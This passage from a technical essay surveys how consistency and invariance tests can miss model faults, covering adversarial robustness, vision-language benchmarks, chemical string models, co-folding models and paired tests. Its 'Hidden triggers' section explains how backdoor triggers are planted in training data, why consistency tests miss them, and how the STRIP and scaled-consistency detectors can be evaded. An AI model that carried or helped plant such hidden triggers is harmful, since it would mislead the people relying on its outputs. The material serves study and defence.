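All of these corruptions come from software. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether models that are robust to such artificial changes are also robust to differences that arise naturally between collections of photographs. They argue that the comparison must account for ordinary accuracy, since a generally better model will also do better on unfamiliar photographs. After this adjustment, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly at best. Only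 training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts.

### Invariance and vulnerability to attack

Invariance to one change can also make a network more sensitive to another. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two pictures. Each is grey (0 in every pixel) except for a single dot, which is white (1) in one picture and black (−1) in the other.

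A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Without further restrictions, it can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. An attacker then has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. The length of this change (its L2 distance) is 1.

If the classifier also has to give the same answer wherever the dot appears, every pixel must have the same weight. The classifier can then use only the sum of the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, the attacker can bring the white dot's sum to zero by darkening each of the 784 pixels by 1/784. The length of this change is

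√(784 × (1/784)²) = 1/28 ≈ 0.036.

For a picture of d pixels it is 1/√d, so at 224 × 224 pixels it is 0.0045. A person would still see a white dot on grey. Singla and colleagues prove a matching result for a simple convolutional network with infinitely many filters, and trained networks of ordinary size behaved roughly the same way.

The effect also appeared on real pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, where fully connected networks, which have no built-in shift invariance, resisted attacks better than shift-invariant ones. The fully connected networks were only 16 to 21% consistent under shifts, so a test based on shifts would have ranked the two types in the opposite order. The two types differ in other ways too, but Singla and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison on the same data sets. When they reduced a convolutional network's shift invariance, it became more resistant to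 attacks.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), found that training networks on larger and larger rotations and shifts made them more robust to those changes but less robust to small changes that an attacker chooses pixel by pixel. Training against stronger pixel attacks also made networks less robust to rotations and shifts. They proved that this trade-off exists in a simple statistical setting and proposed easing it by training on both kinds of change with gradually increasing difficulty.

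The trade-off isn't universal. In experiments with artificial data, Singla and colleagues found that shift invariance reduced robustness only when it both increased the effective number of dimensions in the data and shrank the gap between the classes. The kind of attack also matters. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that networks with built-in rotation equivariance were much less vulnerable than ordinary networks to geometric attacks, the kind of change their design addresses. The consistency penalties in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* worked even better than equivariant designs against rotations and shifts, but that result does not cover pixel attacks.

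*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) re-examined five newer augmentation methods, including CutOut, which blanks out part of a picture, and MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels. It found that these methods made networks harder to attack only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations. On their own, they could make networks easier to attack, although earlier studies had credited such methods with the opposite effect. Flips and rotations helped here, but the larger rotations that Kamath and colleagues used did harm.

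One of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' measures is itself a consistency test. It draws random changes of a fixed length ε and records how often they change the predicted class. They suggest that for inputs with many dimensions, this rate approximates the chance that some change within that length would alter the prediction. The two-dot example contradicts this. If ε is 0.1 in the 28 × 28 picture, an attacker can easily change the prediction, because a length of 0.036 is enough. But a random change of length 0.1 typically moves the picture only about 0.1/28, or 0.0036, towards the boundary, which is a tenth of the distance needed, so the network would pass practically every random test.

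### Vision-language models in 2026

The networks in these experiments are now old, and most only classified images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 newer models that answer questions about images, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They applied 49 kinds of change, 42 of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. Their main comparison covers nine of the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro tests reasoning in academic subjects.

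How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a drastic loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which shifts pixels slightly as if the picture were taken through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. The strongest setting for enlarging a picture by filling in new pixels lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. The table gives average drops in percentage points for some of the simpler changes.

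| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inversion of colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models understand content well but are fragile when a picture's spatial structure changes. They suspect the cause is how these models divide pictures into patches, but they have not tested this directly. The benchmark keeps the same correct option for the altered picture, but a left-right flip changes the right answer to "What is to the left of the car?", and inverting the colours changes the right answer to "What colour is the car?" The models may therefore have lost some points for correct answers about the altered picture. This objection does not apply to glass blur or enlargement, the strongest examples.

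The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro do not mean that the models are more robust there. Removing the picture lowered their accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where they could often answer from the text. Flipping the picture upside down thus removed about 22% of the benefit of having it on MMBench and about 35% on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained little from the original pictures on MMMU-Pro, did slightly better on average with altered ones.

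A small set of tests can easily miss a model's weak spots. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench, 37 of the 42 mild changes were harmless, lowering the score by at most one point, but the worst lowered it by seven. A tester who picked five of the mild changes at random would have about an even chance of seeing only harmless ones. A model's results under mild changes also don't predict its results under strong ones. Molmo2-8B had the largest share of harmless mild changes of the nine models, but also the largest drop in any setting, 33.9 points.

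The models in this comparison have at most 30 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may be less fragile. But within this range, size alone didn't make the models robust, and each family had its own weaknesses. Strong camera-like noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 5.1.

### Molecules after a single edit

A chemical model may be consistent across many ways of writing the same molecule as a string and still fail on similar molecules. *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing molecules from the models' training data. The study controlled the graph edit distance, which is the number of elementary changes, such as replacing an atom or adding a bond, that turn the original molecule into the edited one. All the edited molecules have valid strings. A single edit substantially reduced performance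 on common tasks.

Each edit produces a different molecule, usually with a different right answer, so this is not strictly a consistency test. The tasks include translating between a structure and its systematic name, and predicting QED, a score for how closely a compound resembles known drugs. Software can generate names and calculate QED from the structure, so labeling an edited molecule for these tasks doesn't require a laboratory.

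Wizwand's leaderboard *iupac to molecule translation* lists the best results for turning names into structures, scored by how similar the predicted molecule is to the correct one. The best score falls from 76.0 out of 100 for unedited molecules to 59.6 after one edit, 46.8 after two and 32.4 after five. Almost all of these scores come from Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model.

The decline has at least two possible causes. The models may interpret unfamiliar names less accurately, or they may reproduce the original molecule from training without accounting for the edit. A model that always returned the original would also score lower with each edit, because the correct structure would become less similar to it. Li and colleagues partly reduced the fragility by training models to use similar molecules and their answers as examples in the prompt. This method relies on similar molecules having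 similar properties, which is often but not always true.

Whether an edit is small also depends on the notation. In *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models had to follow instructions to change a molecule and write the new string. Accuracy was about 62% when the correct answer differed from the original string in one or two separate places. It fell to 36% for three places, 29% for four and 19% for five or more. Edits that affect more places are probably also larger on average, so the number of places may not account for the whole drop.

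Spelling alone seems to matter less for this kind of task. *MolLangBench* (Cai et al.) reports that GPT-5 made 85.5% of requested edits correctly but built only 43.0% of molecules correctly from a description. Editing accuracy averaged 77.3% in a robustness check with five sets of rewritten SMILES strings, and varied by only about 2.7 percentage points. A tester who varied only the spelling would have seen little sign of how much the number of affected places matters.

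Language models that read other kinds of graphs as text raise the same difficulty. *Lost in Serialization* separately varies how the nodes are numbered, how the connections are listed, and which syntax is used. Scoring each change separately keeps good results on one from hiding bad results on another.

### When consistency carries over

There is also evidence that consistency under some changes predicts performance under others. Rosenberg and colleagues measured consistency with RAD, a score for how often a system that answers a question correctly also answers a modified version correctly. They trained 45 versions of a question-answering system called LMH, removing between 10% and 99% of the questions of certain types from each version's training data. They used results on three kinds of modified question to predict accuracy on a fourth. Ordinary accuracy alone explained 83% of the variation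 (R² = 0.829), RAD alone explained 90%, and accuracy together with RAD in both directions explained 92%.

The improvement from 83% to 92% is an average of only four results, one for each choice of the fourth kind, and those results varied widely. For a second system, BUTD, ordinary accuracy already predicted almost everything, so RAD could add little.

In the same paper, systems that were about equally consistent under one change often differed under another. FGA and VisDialBERT, two systems for dialogue about pictures, had RAD scores of 91% and 94% on questions translated into German and back, but 31% and 62% on colour questions turned into yes-or-no questions.

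These findings are compatible. The 45 versions were copies of one system that differed mainly in which questions they were trained on, and three of the four modifications turned an open question into a yes-or-no question. A version that handled one such conversion probably handled the others. FGA and VisDialBERT are different systems, and translating a question into another language and back is very different from changing its type.

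Similarity between the tested and untested changes explains much of the evidence on images too. For example, it explains why consistency after removing colour predicted accuracy so well on Deng and colleagues' artistic renderings. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic than Taori and colleagues about transfer from artificial to natural changes. The two groups used different artificial and natural changes, and these may have been more alike in one study than in the other.

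Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend holding back some transformations, as developers do with test data. The developer trains and tunes the model on one set of transformations and tests it on a dissimilar set. This gives better evidence of how the model handles unknown transformations than testing again on familiar ones, though it still covers only those someone thought to include.

Similarity of appearance isn't always what matters. In 2021 Victor Veitch and colleagues gave a causal account of invariance. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as the kind of product in a review whose star rating a network predicts. Let X(z) be the review as it would have read if the product had been z and everything else, including the writer's opinion, had stayed the same. A network f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

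f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Suppose such a network is right about 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, and the two are equally common, so its accuracy is 85%. In the new data, most positive reviews may be about books instead of blenders, but the accuracy stays at 85% because the network uses only the parts of a review that the product does not affect. A network that had learned to treat the word "blender" as a sign of satisfaction would do worse. The guarantee covers changes in how products and ratings go together, but not other changes, such as more sarcasm among the reviewers.

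An ordinary text edit only approximates the counterfactual X(z). If a tester replaces "blender" with "novel" in a product review, the review may still praise a powerful motor. A true counterfactual would change everything that depends on the product.

Veitch and colleagues also show that ordinary data can provide a partial check, but that the right check depends on whether the label shapes the text or the text shapes the label. If the writer's rating shapes the review, a counterfactually invariant network's outputs must be unrelated to the product among reviews with the same rating. If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the outputs must be unrelated to the product across all reviews, unless the data collection favoured particular combinations of product and label. Enforcing the wrong pattern may make the network worse.

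In the portrait example, where models labelled blond men as not blond, Z is the person's sex. To find that mistake, a tester would need pairs of portraits showing people of different sexes with the same hair colour.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker can create a weakness that ordinary tests will miss. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training pictures and labels them with one target class. The network learns to classify normal pictures correctly and to output the target class whenever the square is present. It can be as consistent as any other network on clean pictures and their rotated or blurred copies. Random noise is very unlikely to reproduce the trigger. If the trigger is a particular 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels with 256 possible levels each, noise that sets each pixel at random produces it at a given position about once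 in 5 × 10²¹ attempts.

Even when a test happens to include a backdoor's trigger, the score may hardly change. Suppose a backdoor makes a toxicity model answer "harmless" whenever a SMILES string uses ring number 77. A tester rewrites the strings of 1,000 molecules, each with one ring, and draws the new ring numbers at random from 1 to 100. About ten of the new strings will contain the trigger. If the model would otherwise call 40% of the molecules toxic, about four answers change, and C is about 0.996. The tester would discover the backdoor only by looking at those four disagreements and noticing that the rewritten strings share a ring number.

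Some detectors treat consistent predictions as a warning sign. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends each incoming picture with many unrelated clean pictures and records the network's predictions. Blending does not preserve the right answer, so the predictions for a normal picture vary with the mixture of objects. If the picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the target class. STRIP therefore flags inputs whose predictions have unusually low entropy.

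Junfeng Guo and colleagues proposed a related test in 2023, based on what they call scaled prediction consistency. It multiplies all of a picture's pixel values by 2, 3 and so on, capping them at the maximum, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Predictions for normal pictures tend to change as the picture washes out, while predictions for pictures with a trigger tend to persist. The score is calculated in the same way as an agreement rate, but here a high score suggests that the picture contains a trigger.

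Both methods can raise false alarms, because a normal picture with a very distinctive object may also keep its prediction. An attacker who knows about them can design a trigger that stops working after blending or brightening. The methods also examine one input at a time, so they can flag a trigger only when someone submits a picture containing it.

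## Predictions that stay the same when the answer changes

STRIP detects backdoors by blending images and flagging predictions as suspicious if they stay the same when they should change. Models without a backdoor can also be excessively invariant, meaning that they give the same output for inputs whose right answers differ.

A model with this fault can score higher on a consistency test, because the test uses only changes that keep the right answer the same. Suppose two models predict whether a molecule binds to an enzyme, and the enzyme binds L-alanine but not its mirror image, D-alanine. One model uses the marks that distinguish the two forms in a SMILES string, but its prediction sometimes changes when the string starts from a different atom. The other model ignores the marks. It gets the higher consistency score, although it must be wrong about one of the two forms.

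To find such errors, the tester has to make changes that alter the right answer. As with a 6 turned into a 9, a model that predicts the same class before and after such a change must be wrong at least once. Let R, the response rate, be the share of inputs for which the prediction changes, and let e and e* be the error rates on the original and edited inputs. Then

e + e* ≥ 1 − R.

For numerical predictions, suppose the right answers for two inputs differ by D and the predictions differ by a smaller amount d. The sizes of the two errors then add up to at least D − d. The model that predicts boiling points by counting atoms makes the same prediction for ethanol and dimethyl ether, whose boiling points differ by about 103 degrees, so its two errors add up to at least about 103 degrees.

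### New pictures with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that makes this fault easy to see. Most classifiers discard information as they process a picture. This one is invertible. It turns the picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which the picture can be recovered exactly. For ImageNet, it chooses a class using only 1,000 of these numbers, the logits, one for each class.

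The researchers combined the logits from one picture with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new picture. The new picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network classified ordinary pictures about as accurately as two standard networks, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

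Jacobsen and colleagues describe this as changing a picture's content without changing the hidden activations. In the invertible network, only the activations that determine the class stay the same, because two different pictures must differ somewhere in their full set of activations. They also attacked ResNet-152, an ordinary network, by adjusting one picture until its logits nearly matched another's, and found the same fault. All these pictures are artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often users would encounter such pictures.

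### Why they blame the training loss

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, gives the network no reason to use everything in a picture that bears on its class. Let s be the logits, n the unused numbers and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In an invertible network, the information that a picture x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

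I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

Training on cross-entropy increases I(y; s). Once the logits predict the training labels well, the loss is low, even if the unused numbers also fully describe the object. In one network trained this way, a separate classifier given only the unused numbers was more accurate than the network's logits.

The researchers added a single pixel, whose position revealed the digit, to pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary ResNet and the invertible network both learned the training pictures without error. When the researchers removed the pixel, the error rate was 73.8% for the ResNet and 57.1% for the invertible network. A network that relies on the pixel would also keep its prediction if someone replaced the digit and left the pixel in place.

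Their alternative loss adds a second network, trained to predict the class from the unused numbers, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits. With this loss, the invertible network's error rate without the pixel was 34.7%. The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new method with the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the improvement is 22 points. The method requires an invertible network.

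The loss is only part of the explanation. In these training data, the pixel and the digit predict the label equally well, so a rule that uses only the pixel makes no training errors. Ordinary cross-entropy would also have penalised that rule if some training pictures had the pixel in the wrong place.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. Let O(x) be the label people would give an input x, and let f(x) be the model's prediction. An attacker starts with an x that the model classifies correctly and changes it into x*, with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε limits the size of the change.

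| Kind | Model's prediction | Label people give |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | assumed unchanged |
| Invariance-based | f(x*) = f(x) | O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* still belongs to a recognisable class |

Invariance-based attacks need the limit on the size of the change because, without it, any handwritten 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as an attack on every picture of an 8.

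Searching for only one kind of fault can miss half of a model's faults. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignores ten of the 500 coordinates when it measures a point's distance from the centre, yet it is nearly 100% accurate on random test points.

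An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the omitted coordinates, and the prediction stays "inner". The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere until most of its length lies in the omitted coordinates and the prediction flips to "inner". A consistency test, which searches for flipped predictions, finds none for points that start on the inner sphere, because no movement along that sphere makes the measured distance large enough.

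### Why fixing one kind can cause the other

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Ordinary pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. If each pixel switches fully between black (0) and white (1), the L2 distance is √20, or about 4.5. Lightening 650 background pixels of the same picture by 0.2 each would give a larger distance, 0.2 × √650 or about 5.1, but the picture would still show a 3.

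A model that keeps its prediction under every change of up to 5.1 will call the 5 a 3, but one that keeps it only for changes of up to 4.4 may misread the lightened 3, so no single limit rules out both errors.

An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could store one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example belongs to the right class, so every label would be correct.

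Tests that rewrite SMILES strings don't face this conflict, because they don't rely on a distance.

### A certified model and 40 human judges

To measure the trade-off, Tramèr and colleagues edited digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each picture, a program found the closest training digit of another class, after trying small rotations and shifts, and made the picture as similar to that digit as the limit allowed. The program used no classifier, so the edits could not favour one over another. Forty people then labelled the edited pictures, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

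When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of 100 automated edits succeeded. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and 88% of these succeeded.

The researchers then tested a 2019 model by Zhang and colleagues that is mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the automated edits, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, but its predictions matched the human judges' labels only about 60% of the time (the paper reports both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made edits, its predictions matched the judges' labels 12% of the time.

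A model that always kept the original label should score about 63% and 12%, the shares of edits that did not succeed. The certified model therefore seems to have ignored almost every successful edit. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label remains right everywhere within the limit.

Other models that resist small changes had the same weakness. On successful automated edits with the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 51% of the time, while five networks with various defences agreed 8 to 27% of the time. On edits that changed only a small number of pixels, the ordinary network agreed 80% of the time and the others 27 to 58%. When the researchers trained networks to resist larger changes, agreement fell further. The ordinary network did best on each set of edits, though the sets are small.

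### Beyond handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image dataset on which models strongly resisted pixel changes. They argue that larger images have the same problem, but that models for them were not yet robust enough for it to show. As an example, they replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second altered version by adding random noise at the same L2 distance from the original. The noise is barely visible. A model robust to every change of that size would have to give the pineapple version the same label as the original. The example illustrates what such robustness would imply and does not measure an existing model.

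They also explain that an overly invariant model can do well on an ordinary test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned, which lets crude features predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly informative within MNIST about whether a digit is an 8, though in general it should reveal little, and it remains informative under changes of 0.4 per pixel.

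Data augmentation makes some of these crude features less useful. When training included small rotations and shifts, the networks agreed with the human judges more often. However, networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no defence. Training networks to ignore harmless changes therefore only partly protected them against harmful ones.

### Mirror-image molecules

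In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to use `@` and `@@`, the marks that distinguish mirror-image molecules in SMILES strings. They trained three model designs to translate randomly ordered strings into canonical ones. The models soon predicted most symbols correctly, but their accuracy on `@` and `@@` stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 for more than 30,000 training steps. A model that put marks in the right places but chose between the two at random would score about 0.5.

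Accuracy on the marks then rose abruptly. In one collection of commercially available molecules, the share of perfect translations jumped from about 0.5 to 0.9. The jump occurred in all three designs, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the delay. One fully trained model correctly translated 99.97% of the strings in this collection that had such marks. When the researchers disabled three of its attention heads (components that relate symbols to each other), the figure fell to 81.6%. Disabling three randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

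These models could learn the distinction because their task required it. Li and colleagues note that developers deliberately train many chemical language models on strings without stereochemical marks. Such a model receives the same string for both forms of alanine, so it has to make the same prediction for each.

Models that use atoms' positions in space can have the same difficulty. *3DCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well representations of 4,057 drug-like molecules separate mirror-image forms. It varied the molecules' shapes slightly so that a model could not succeed by using incidental differences. The table shows the separation score, for which 0.5 is chance.

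| Representation | Separation of mirror images |
|---|---|
| MACE | 0.485 |
| E3FP | 0.486 |
| MolSpectra | 0.545 |
| GemNet | 0.577 |
| UniMol | 0.622 |
| FMG | 0.706 |
| MolAE | 0.782 |

The paper's text describes FMG as matching or exceeding MolAE on this score, but FMG scores lower in the paper's table. All the learned representations improved after training specifically on mirror images, and FMG reached almost 0.999. The low scores therefore partly reflect what the models had learned before the test.

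MACE treats reflections as a symmetry. This is correct for its original purpose of predicting energies, because mirror-image molecules have the same energy in isolation. The invariance is excessive if a chemist uses MACE's representation to predict binding to an enzyme. Enzymes are built from one mirror-image form of their components, so they can bind two mirror-image molecules differently.

### Activity cliffs

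An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potencies against the same biological target. According to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* (2026), replacing a single atom can change a molecule's binding strength tenfold to a thousandfold. Such pairs are difficult for models that give similar predictions for similar inputs.

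Suppose two molecules differ a hundredfold in potency, which is 2 units on the logarithmic scale chemists use. If a model predicts the same value for both, its errors add up to at least 2 units, so it must be wrong by a factor of ten or more for at least one molecule.

van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, compared 24 methods on 30 biological targets. They counted a pair as a cliff if the molecules were more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures and their potencies differed at least tenfold. Depending on the target, between 7% and 52% of the molecules belonged to at least one such pair. All the methods struggled with these molecules, and simpler methods that use calculated descriptors did better than neural networks. The networks that read SMILES had trained on ten strings per molecule. That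 training encourages consistency between spellings, but it gives a network no help in telling similar molecules apart.

In a 2023 correction, van Tilborg and colleagues reported that a software bug had mislabelled some cliff pairs and affected the training-test split. They retrained the models, and the conclusions stayed the same. The benchmark leaves out cliffs between mirror-image molecules, so it does not test the fault that 3DCS measures.

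Evidence for cliffs in other properties is less clear. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports errors at least 15% higher in "cliff-heavy" regions of QM9, a collection of small molecules with calculated properties. But the average similarity of the cliff pairs was about 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of these pairs are not small edits, and the higher errors may have another cause.

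### Ligands that stay in an altered binding site

Drug researchers use co-folding models to predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models, including AlphaFold 3. They started with the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ligand in three different ways:

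- with glycine, which has almost no side chain and leaves the site nearly empty
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity

All four models kept ATP in place when the site was empty. When the site was full of phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put ATP entirely inside it, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved ATP but kept it close to the original site. With the dissimilar amino acids, the models again placed ATP in its original position.

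Whether these predictions are wrong depends on what the real molecules would do. Masters and colleagues estimated this with physical simulations, in which the probability that ATP stayed bound was 0.61 for the original protein, 0.42 for the empty site, and zero for the other two changes. Keeping ATP in the empty site is therefore not clearly a mistake, and the evidence of excessive invariance comes from the other two changes. They did not test the altered proteins in the laboratory.

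The researchers then altered the binding sites in 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Under each of the three changes, it kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. One likely reason is that the models look up related proteins in databases, and changing a few amino acids often leaves the search results, and therefore much of the input, the same. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four leading methods on 2,600 newer complexes and concluded that the methods largely memorise ligand positions from their training data.

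The same model can react too little to one change and too much to another. Chai-1 left ATP inside a site full of phenylalanine, but it moved glucose out of its site in another protein when Masters and colleagues added a single methyl group to the sugar. Although they describe this as the expected response, the altered sugar stayed bound with a probability of 0.81 in their own simulations. The probability fell to 0.06 only after they added a second methyl group. Chai-1 therefore seems to have reacted too early to the changes in glucose.

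AlphaFold 3's predictions of the protein's own shape also change little. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested it on 200 proteins with deliberately disruptive mutations. On average, single-chain proteins kept the same overall predicted fold even with 40% of their amino acids replaced. Another model, ESMFold, changed its predictions much more. But the study compared each model only with its own original prediction, so this does not show that ESMFold was more accurate. The results are more informative for 15 proteins that experiments have shown can switch between folds. Changing the regions responsible for switching still had little effect on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

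### Testing both kinds of change together

The remedy is to pair each change that keeps the answer with a small change that alters it. For a model that has to decide whether a string represents L-alanine, a test would go as follows:

1. Start with an input whose right answer is known, such as `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`, which is L-alanine.
2. Rewrite it without changing the answer. `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C` is still L-alanine.
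3. Make the smallest edit that changes the answer. `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` is D-alanine.
4. Run the model on all three strings.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and report both C, the share of predictions that survive the rewriting, and R, the share that change after the edit.

The edit that changes the answer should be no larger than the one that keeps it. Otherwise, a model could pass by reacting to large changes and ignoring small ones. In the alanine example, the rewriting that keeps the answer alters more of the text than the edit that changes it, so such a model would fail.

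The table gives results for three invented models on 100 sets of this kind. Each form is the original in half of the sets. The constant model always answers "L". The hypersensitive model is usually right about the original string, but any change to the text reverses its answer.

| Model | C | R | Accuracy on originals | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Hypersensitive | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
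| Sound | 95% | 90% | 92% | 80% |

An ordinary consistency test would rank the constant model first, and a test that used only answer-changing edits would rank the hypersensitive model first. C + R − 1 measures how much more often predictions change when they should than when they shouldn't. It is zero for the constant model, the hypersensitive model and a model that flips a coin each time, but 0.85 for the sound model.

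A model can score high on both rates and still be inaccurate. A model that always confused L with D would score 100% on each and be wrong about every string. The error would show in the share of sets with all three answers right, which would be 0%.

Language researchers have used similar tests for years. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually ones that changed the right answer, and called an example and its edited versions a contrast set. Their strictest score counts a set as correct only if the model gets every example in it right. In the same year, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which combines invariance tests with directional tests, where the prediction should move in a known direction or at least not in the opposite one.

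Sieben and Zimmermann tested whether a classifier could tell the embeddings of original and rewritten strings apart. They paired this with a test on ten structural edits, using 1,000 pairs of molecules for each edit. The classifier should detect the edits but not the rewriting.

Standard chemical fingerprints came close to this ideal, missing only the replacement of an atom by another isotope. The language models' embeddings varied with the spelling and also missed some real changes, because pretraining had made the models insensitive to some differences between mirror-image forms, whereas an untrained network with random weights could detect the switch from `@` to `@@`. The test could miss a difference that takes another form in each pair, because the classifier relies on a trace that many pairs share.

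### The cost of knowing the new answer

Unlike a consistency test, the answer-changing half of a paired test requires information about the new answer, and how much work it takes to get that information depends on the task.

Software can supply the correct answer when it follows from a molecule's structure, as with the number of rings or the mirror-image form. In other cases, the tester knows only that the answer must change, which is enough to calculate R and the error bound but not to check whether the new prediction is right. For a directional test, the tester must also know whether the answer should rise or fall. For instance, lengthening a straight chain of carbon atoms raises the boiling point, so a model that predicts a lower one for the longer chain has made a mistake. Even the atom-counting model could pass this test, since longer chains have more atoms.

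Each new molecule's potency usually has to be measured in a laboratory. Testers can't know in advance which small edits will change potency sharply, so many of these measurements would find no cliff. The activity-cliff benchmark avoided new measurements by using published ones, which limits it to molecules that chemists had already made and tested.

For pictures and text, people have to make or check the edits. Tramèr and colleagues' program took minutes per picture, and 45% to 79% of its edits, depending on the limit, did not change the label people gave. Editing by hand worked far better at the 0.4 limit. Tramèr and colleagues also cite Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to change the meaning of a text with as few edits as possible.

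A small set of labelled edits can expose a serious fault. The certified model's predictions differed from human labels on 88% of 50 hand-made edits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 94% for edits of that kind. Ruling out a rare fault takes many more edits. If a model had passed all 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and lowering that upper bound below 1% would take about 300 edits without a failure.
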